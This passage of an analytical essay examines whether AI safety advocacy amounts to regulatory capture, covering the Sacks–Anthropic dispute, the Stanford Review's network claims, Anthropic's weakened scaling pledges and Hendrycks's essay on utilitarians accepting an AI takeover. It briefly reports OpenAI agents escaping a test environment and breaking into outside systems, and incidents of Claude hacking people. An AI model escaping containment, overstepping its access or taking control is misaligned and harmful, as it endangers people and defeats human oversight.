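The economist George Stigler gave this suspicion its classic form in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that companies lobby more than customers do because each company has more at stake. For example, if a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and gives the $500 million to five companies, each company stands to gain $100 million and will hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer will write a letter over $5.

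People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. According to a later assessment in ProMarket, a publication of a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, he claimed too much when he wrote that this happens "as a rule".

Bruce Yandle added moral campaigners to this account. When he went to work for the US government, he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut competitors for a day. The Baptists make the moral case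 for the laws, and the bootleggers quietly give politicians money.

Only the bootleggers in this story have to act in bad faith, and they don't have to work with the Baptists, who may even be right about drink. An AI safety researcher could likewise be honest, unpaid by any company and correct about the danger, and still help a large company get a rule that it wants for other reasons. The researcher's sincerity therefore doesn't answer Yandle's version of the charge. But a company's profit doesn't show that the rule is bad. Limits on logging may have been necessary to protect the northern spotted owl even though, as Yandle later described, they raised timber prices and the timber company Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent in a year.

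The details of a rule are a better guide. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), notes that bootleggers would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition rather than less drinking. He advises looking for rules that demand a particular technology, exempt existing producers or treat newcomers more strictly. In AI, a licence that today's leading companies receive automatically would be suspicious, and a rule that applies only to the most powerful models would be less so.

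Yandle's theory fits AI awkwardly in one respect. He describes two distinct groups, with the bootleggers mostly out of sight. But the heads of the AI companies give interviews about the danger and ask for rules in public, and Anthropic's founders would have to be both groups at once. Yandle does mention bootleggers who pose as Baptists, such as corn growers who started citing global warming when Congress threatened their ethanol subsidy. But a founder who really fears AI and also profits from it isn't posing, and even the founder would find it hard to say which motive was at work.

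### The accusation in 2023

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect a cartel of approved AI suppliers. He also said that people who take salaries or grants to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. By that standard, a doctor who is paid to warn people about smoking is probably a bootlegger too. Classing people this way also loses the best feature of Yandle's theory, which is that it works without accusing the campaigners of anything.

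The charge spread that October, as Britain prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and told worried academics that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. His complaint to the academics is close to Yandle's original theory, since he thought they would help to create a monopoly but did not accuse them of wanting one.

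In the same month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees that would write AI rules. Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering lawmakers towards remote dangers and towards licensing, which could protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the criticism also raised a possible conflict of interest.

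The payments are good evidence of access. To show influence, someone would have to compare the offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that didn't, or find a bill that a fellow had changed. To show service to the industry, they would also have to find that the fellows' influence benefited the companies. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate, through a long-established scientific society. Companies that wanted friendly staff in Congress could evidently pay for them without help from effective altruists.

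### David Sacks, Anthropic and the conditions for showing capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the accusation while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

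Political scientists know how to test Sacks's claim. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think people conclude far too readily that capture has occurred, and they set three conditions for showing it.

| What an accuser has to show | Sacks's charge in October 2025 |
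|---|---|
| An account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong | Missing. Whether a safety rule is excessive depends on how dangerous the models are, which is what the two sides disagree about. |
| A shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's | Doubtful. Some states had passed laws, but the federal government had been removing AI rules. |
| Intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift | Partly met. Anthropic openly campaigned for rules, but its campaigning does not show that it meant to exclude rivals. |

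Carpenter and Moss would not accept a motive in place of the third condition. They quote a P. D. James character who remarks that every death is suspicious to someone who looks only at motive. They also would not accept evidence that a company benefits from a rule, since it could benefit by luck or because the rule is good for nearly everyone. They even reject an 1892 letter that capture scholars like to cite, in which a lawyer advised a railroad president to make use of the new railway regulator instead of trying to abolish it. The letter shows what one interested observer expected the regulator to become, not how it later behaved.

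Even proven capture is not always a reason to scrap a rule. Suppose a safety law brings benefits worth $10 billion and costs $4 billion to follow, and company lobbyists then weaken it, destroying $3 billion of its value. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still $3 billion better off than with no law. If the lobbyists destroyed $7 billion of value, the public would be $1 billion worse off than with no law. Repealing or replacing the law would be the sensible remedy only in this second case, which they call strong capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

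New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" and notes some controversy over whether even the book's best example, the board that once regulated American airlines, meets it. Carpenter has since suggested, in ProMarket, that researchers could take the public interest to be whatever Congress intended when it passed a law. That is a sensible way to judge an agency, but it doesn't help when people are debating whether to pass the law. Sacks failed to prove his charge against Anthropic, but almost anyone would have failed under this definition, and the charge could still be true.

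Sacks had better grounds for the charge in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for AI development to slow down. By then he had left his White House post and chaired the president's council of science advisers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he replied that the two companies were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, under which injured customers can sue.

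The companies answer that none of them can safely stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back while the others press on. The usual solution is a binding agreement, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by saying that it protected public safety. Both an honest company and a cartel would therefore want an antitrust waiver for a slowdown.

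Yandle's advice about details is useful here. A cartel would want to limit newcomers while its members kept selling what they already had. An honest agreement would restrain the most advanced companies most, let outsiders check that they had slowed down, and probably allow smaller rivals to catch up. Sacks is right to be wary of a waiver before anybody has seen its terms. His own remedy, product liability, works after someone has been hurt, so it suits harm from a faulty medical chatbot but could not address human extinction.

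### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

By November 2025, Sacks had widened his criticism from one company to a movement. He argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network that he said was funded by billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has catalogued hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules and traced much of their money to a few donors. She is right that the funding is concentrated. But Bankman-Fried's foundation had collapsed three years earlier, and people have reasons of their own to dislike AI, such as concern for their jobs and privacy.

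In mid-September 2026, days after the calls for a slowdown, the rest of the administration joined in. The Pentagon published its post praising "Americanism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

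Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lost a customer because of that refusal, which doesn't fit well with the charge that effective altruism serves its profits.

These officials said that effective altruism would weaken America by slowing AI down while China went ahead. They rarely claimed that it made AI companies richer. Forlini adds that the administration also feared a slowdown would cause a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had pushed up. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. She cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown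 since the attacks began.

Some of the pressure for rules came from Trump's own supporters. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First, asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists had helped to start the group, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that poses as grassroots but hides wealthy backers. That is a fair question about the group's money, but it doesn't explain why Bannon signed, since he was already willing to attack Silicon Valley.

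### The *Stanford Review*'s investigation

The most detailed version of the charge appeared at the end of October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

Wang begins with an accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills in Congress. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with organisational help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang then connects the people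 involved to effective altruism or to Anthropic:

- Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.
- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. He donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group that Anthropic funds.
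- Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, gives away money.
- Anthropic ranks first or second among the sources of donations to Lieu and Obernolte.

As a description of a network, this is mostly accurate, and readers of the letter could reasonably want to know it, but several of the links are weak. The FTX fund closed in November 2022, so its money reached Longview well before Hedley became a director there. The founder of the Roots of Progress Institute is best known for promoting faster technological progress, so his institute is an unlikely place to recruit support for a slowdown. US law forbids companies from donating directly to candidates for Congress, so the donations listed under Anthropic's name must come from its staff or a political committee.

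The larger problem is that Wang would have found these links even if nobody had planned anything. A few donors pay for most AI safety work, and people who have worried about AI for ten years tend to have forum accounts. Suppose 90 per cent of safety campaigners would have such links if there were a secret plan, and 85 per cent if there were none. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a plan would raise that to 51 per cent after finding a link. These percentages are invented, but the real ones are probably just as close together.

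The same method would implicate the *Stanford Review* itself. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student in 1987. He later gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, invested in DeepMind, backed OpenAI and spoke at the first EA Summit. These connections don't show that the newspaper takes orders from effective altruists.

"Premeditated" is also the wrong word for what Wang describes. Nobody accuses effective altruists of arranging the escape of OpenAI's agents, and it is normal for a campaign group to publish a letter a week after a frightening accident. Better evidence would be a plan that predates the accident, a grant that depended on the letter's wording, or messages in which a company's executives approved the text. The letter's organisers named the two nonprofits that had helped them, so that help was not secret.

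Wang also overstates what the employees asked for, describing the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter and would have gone further, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter carefully separates laying the groundwork for a later intervention from asking for one now. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as being able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

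The organisers do not appear to serve the whole industry either. Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, led a public campaign in 2025 against the company's plan to free its business from nonprofit control, and Encode supported Elon Musk's attempt to stop the same plan in court. A suspicious reader could answer that whatever hurts OpenAI helps Anthropic. Cases where the two groups had treated Anthropic leniently would support that suspicion.

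Others used the same method that autumn. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) tries to discredit the AI-testing nonprofit METR partly by noting that it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. That reasoning would also make METR an arm of the Trump administration. The article suggests, more interestingly, that alarming test results, grants for journalists and demands for more testing could reinforce one another without anyone coordinating them. This is a claim about incentives, which a list of past employers can't establish.

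Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes a similar accusation about the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September. Goertzel, who develops AI, says that Coxon had long feared AI, belonged to the movement before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and timed his exit with the help of allies who knew how to attract attention. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and reports that Coxon left two months before his equity vested. If Goertzel is right, activists used a company's name to spread their message, which is nearly the opposite of a company using activists.

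### Who would be using whom

Sacks and his allies have made two accusations that are in tension. When they warn of a movement whose billionaires want to halt American AI, they imply that effective altruists control the companies, or hope to, and that shareholders lose money when a company follows their philosophy. But they also accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering for profit, which implies that a company is using effective altruists to make money for its shareholders.

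Evidence that the movement controls a company would be decisions that went strongly against the company's interests, made by people from the movement who had the power to enforce them. The best-known attempt came in November 2023, when OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism helped dismiss Altman. He was back within five days, and they soon left the board. Anthropic is a more plausible case because several of its founders have a history with the movement, as did some of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board. But Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and people with a history in a movement don't have to take instructions from it.

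Evidence that a company was using the movement would include company documents that treat the movement as a lobbying asset, or money that arrived when a group's message suited the company and stopped when it didn't. It would also include a pattern of the movement changing its demands whenever the company's commercial interests changed. Effective altruists could work at Anthropic whether or not the company was using the movement, so a list of those it employs can't settle the question.

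The two could still be true of different people or at different times. Believers might start a company that later finds their reputation useful. An accuser who says this has to give dates and explain what the company did when a safety rule would have cost it money.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Nearly everyone who makes this charge would benefit if governments regulated AI lightly. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many start-ups that would have to pay for compliance, though it has also invested in OpenAI, so a win for large companies would not hurt all of its investments. Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies. LeCun's employer at the time was giving away open models that strict licensing might have made illegal. The Pentagon wants AI without conditions set by the seller.

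*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has extensive investments. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted 449 of his stakes in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman for Sacks said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

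These interests suggest what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed against the public interest. One of their examples is pre-emption, in which national law or a national regulator overrides state laws on the same matter. Sacks has pressed for pre-emption in AI. Carpenter and Moss think industries now probably push to weaken rules more often than to add them, which is some reason to look at least as hard at investors who oppose AI regulation as at companies that ask for it.

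Sacks's critics would have to meet the same conditions that he failed to meet. His investments gave him a motive, and federal policy moved in the direction investors wanted, but Trump had his own reasons, including China and the stock market, and might have done the same without Sacks. The administration has also intervened in the industry at times. Fortune reports that in the summer of 2026 it spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, with few published rules, and that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks. Anthropic could withstand the delay, but start-ups might well find such unpredictable decisions harder to cope with than a published safety rule.

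## The charge from inside AI safety that the movement is too close to the companies

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction think their own movement has failed to oppose the companies causing the danger. They say friendship, careers, prestige and money lead members to excuse businesses they would otherwise try to stop. Unlike David Sacks, they think the warnings are true, and they want the movement to act on them.

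Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey that asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, answered that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, answered that outsiders can't easily trust stated motives when they lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

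### Friends at the companies

Holly Elmore founded the US branch of PauseAI, which campaigns publicly for a halt to the most advanced AI development. She tried for some time to change effective altruism from within, then told her fellow effective altruists that she was giving up. She wrote that trying had made her a hypocrite, because she kept telling other people they were deluded to think they could change an AI company from inside. She said she would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to company staff, but would help any of them who wanted to leave.

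A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 thought it unfair and unwise to write off people like that. Another cited a poll of users of the movement's online forum. Thirteen per cent wanted artificial general intelligence never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI at a safe American company.

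So most of those polled already favoured stopping in some circumstances, and Elmore objects to how such people behave. By the movement's own arithmetic, someone who thinks a company has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody expects it to cause 800 million deaths. Elmore and her allies find it bizarre that such a person would recommend its jobs to a friend.

These critics explain the closeness mostly by ordinary social pressure. One person who replied to Elmore thought members keep quiet because they fear the social consequences of speaking up. Most members also can't judge whether working inside a company helps, so they defer to people who say it does, and many of those people have jobs or friends there. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) reports that about 600 employees other than the founders were each worth at least $100 million on paper at the opening price on the first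 day of trading. Someone whose closest friends are among these employees will probably hear more good arguments for the company than against it.

The movement appears to have been more lenient with Anthropic than with OpenAI over similar conduct, though this is only one case. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, threatening to take away shares they had already earned. People in AI safety were furious. That summer they learned that Anthropic had put secret clauses against criticism into some severance agreements, and the news drew far less attention. Anthropic had not threatened anybody's earned shares, which justifies some of the difference. Nor was the movement silent about Anthropic, since a prominent rationalist, Oliver Habryka, made the clauses public.

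### What the critics want instead

MIRI wants an international halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, so they see little advantage in a company being careful. MIRI has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI models and tracks the chips. According to Transformer, the two men treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades before turning to it. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the following month.

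Ordinary members of the public started PauseAI. Shaastra reports that Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began coordinating with others online in 2023, and that the group grew to have chapters in 15 countries. UnHerd likens the methods of Stop AI, a more radical group, to those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protests.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, favors a less restrictive approach than a halt. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks that AI companies could in principle meet while continuing their work. But he is at least as harsh about Anthropic as the people who want a halt are. He told Nolan, without giving a number, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is not the most careless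 company, since whichever company is furthest ahead has the best chance of building something uncontrollable first.

The *Stanford Review* had presented Guidelight and another nonprofit, Encode AI, as parts of a network linked to Anthropic. Adler's remark doesn't fit that theory well, and neither does the long list of complaints about Anthropic that Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, published in October 2026.

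Many people in AI safety doubt that a popular movement would help. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a movement broad enough to draw large crowds would campaign on data centres and child safety, and might drop extinction altogether. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, the group whose letter Steve Bannon signed, answers that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whoever organises voters will shape it.

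There is also a risk of violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The climate movement has frightened people for decades with few attacks on oil executives, so alarming messages don't inevitably lead to violence. But a small movement could lose a great deal of public sympathy if one person linked to it turned violent.

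### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that drew more than 160 million views (reproduced in Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*). He accused both of racing straight to a superintelligence that improves itself. He has also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

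Some people doubted Coxon's authority. In *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout (2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". That overlooks the rest of Coxon's three years in the industry. A fairer criticism is that a pretraining researcher knows how fast the models are improving but may know much less about how well his colleagues can control them.

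One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger came to Anthropic from MIRI and leads its alignment science. He was probably not afraid of embarrassing the company, since he wrote this while it was preparing to sell shares. Elmore's complaint still stands, though, because Hubinger agreed with Coxon but did not resign.

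Anthropic's own answer was more conventional. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. That same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August (Fortune, 2026).

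Many of Anthropic's staff share some of Coxon's worries. When *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, its signatories included 533 people at Anthropic, about a tenth of the company, among them the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But employees risk very little by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed. Coxon, by contrast, gave up his job and the shares he would have received two months later.

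### The protest and the MisAnthropic Statement

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful ones. Under such a ban, Anthropic could keep selling Claude but would have to give up what many researchers expect to be the fastest way to improve it. Coxon was among the speakers.

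The crowd was about as large as the one outside the same company in March, which Transformer estimated at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Coxon's enormous audience had evidently not produced a large protest.

The day before the listing, a group of well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Its signatories include Soares, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Combs (2026) adds in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics think the company has retreated on its promises about regulation.

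Several signatories compete with Anthropic or would gain from its troubles. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and now runs another AI firm. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon also signed. Under the name Beff Jezos, he is a leading voice of the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

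The statement makes no specific demand. A coalition like this can agree that Anthropic is bad without agreeing on what should happen next, because Soares and Verdon want nearly opposite things. Climate campaigners, by contrast, can use very different tactics because they agree on an overall goal, the researcher Cathy Rogers says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) said the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

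The Center also publishes *AI Frontiers*, the magazine that ran Connor Williams's essay on the day of the listing. Williams argues that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to oppose them and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. A reader who saw the statement, the newsletter and the essay in the same week might have thought they came from three independent sources.

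The critics of effective altruism's ties to the AI industry also have ties to the industry, though this doesn't make their criticism wrong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, became a safety adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. The Center has also received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, whose founders were early investors in Anthropic, but it still attacked Anthropic.

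### What Anthropic promised

According to the statement, Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Two pledges are in dispute, and the evidence for them is very different.

The first is that Anthropic would not push the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. Several people believed this after talking with Amodei. Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer in rationalist circles, recalled a conversation with him in October 2022. Branwen had understood that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for others to raise the standard. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reported a similar understanding.

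Anthropic was vaguer in writing. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, said the company did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. But the same spring, journalists obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Staff answered complaints by saying the company had never committed to avoid this.

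They seem to be right that it never published one. That partly defends the company, but it makes the movement look worse, because people who thought the technology might kill everyone relied on what a friend had told them in private and did not get it in writing.

Anthropic made the second pledge in writing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The policy sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases anything more dangerous. Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became too capable for it to make them safe. A new version in 2024 added a loophole, which said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

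In February 2026 the third version dropped the promise to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk. It is accurate to say that Anthropic "weakened" its commitments, but unfair to say it did so "quietly", since Kaplan explained the change to a national magazine.

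Calvin's list in October included the policy, and Amodei replied to him at length. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business that began before the call to pace the frontier |
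| A scaling policy that no longer promises to slow or stop alone, and a weaker parallel framework with no binding rules on using models internally | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude hacked people, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill overriding much state law | Could have been handled better |

Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the release of a model with advanced hacking skills, and refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the others. He wrote that this works far better if that company is "at the frontier". Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real,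 though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

Amodei's reasoning is coherent, and he says the company has thought this way for years. But it is nearly the reverse of what Branwen and Moskovitz thought they had heard. It also makes the strategy hard to test, because a company that must stay at the frontier to do good will always have a reason not to slow down alone. The 2023 policy was valuable because it specified in advance when Anthropic would stop, regardless of what its rivals did. The company removed that condition just as its models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter.

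### Utilitarians and the replacement of humanity

Hendrycks also charges that some people at AI companies might accept human extinction. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. On this view, the wellbeing of AI systems counts if they can feel. If they could also be happier than people, use less energy and exist in far greater numbers, giving them nearly everything might produce the most wellbeing.

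Suppose a government must choose between two futures. In one, eight billion people stay in charge permanently and build no conscious machines. In the other, AI systems take control, a trillion machine minds live as happily as people do, and humans have an even chance of dying out. A total utilitarian counts 8 billion happy lives in the first future and an average of 1,004 billion in the second. Hendrycks fears that someone who thinks this way would choose the second future without wishing anybody dead. Such a person might even help AI systems take over after the public had voted to keep humans in control.

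Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, philosophers close to effective altruism, have written that total wellbeing would be much greater in the long run in a world populated by digital minds than in one with "life as we know it". They also considered a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks answers that the compromise still shows which side they would choose if they could not have both.

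The argument follows from its premises, but the evidence about company staff is weak. Hendrycks relies on Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who guesses that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent think AI will simply be fitter to survive. One researcher's guess about a whole profession doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders believe. The essay's evidence about them consists of marriages, a shared house and past links to effective altruism. Most respondents to the LessWrong survey leaned towards consequentialism, but that is a much broader family of views, and many consequentialists would give extra weight to human survival.

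The clearest statements come from people outside the movement. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner whom Hendrycks classes as an accelerationist, said human extinction might be "OK" if humans were holding the universe back. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites the writer David A. Price, who calls such figures "cheerful apocalyptics". Hendrycks quotes Verdon as another example. Two months later, Verdon signed the statement that Hendrycks's organisation led.

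Utilitarians also have a strong reason to fear losing control of AI. A machine with the wrong goal would fill the galaxy with whatever served that goal, which may include no happy minds at all. A utilitarian who follows the usual argument about misaligned AI should therefore want to solve alignment first, as most people do. Utilitarians and the public would disagree only later, if someone could build a reliably kind AI and the public still preferred to keep humans in charge.

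Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies. That would give officials the alarming power to judge employees by their moral philosophy. Requiring several people to approve any step that gives an AI system more control would guard against reckless accelerationists and thieves as well as reckless utilitarians.

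### Whether outsiders would do better

Defenders of working with the companies note that outside pressure hasn't stopped the race either. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023, and no leading company paused. This argument holds only if outside pressure has had a fair test, and for most of its history the movement put its money and talent into research and private persuasion. Its protests have rarely drawn more than a couple of hundred people. A failed attempt to reform a company from within may also leave that company stronger, whereas a failed protest leaves the race roughly where it was.

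Defenders also say that AI companies would be worse without safety-minded staff. That is plausible if less careful people would take the same jobs, and if executives act on what the careful ones tell them. But it leaves out the staff's effect on the company's recruitment and reputation. Suppose the safety staff cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, but their good name helps the company grow so fast that the chance rises by three. They would have done harm overall, even though each of them did the job well. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people on both sides tend to assume numbers that justify the career they have already chosen.

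Coxon's job in pretraining was to make the models more capable, so the usual defence of safety staff hardly applies to him. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and could replace him, so his leaving probably did not slow it down. He reached far more people by resigning than he could have by arguing with his managers, but the next person to quit is unlikely to get 160 million views.

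## The reply that the fears are sincere and older than the companies

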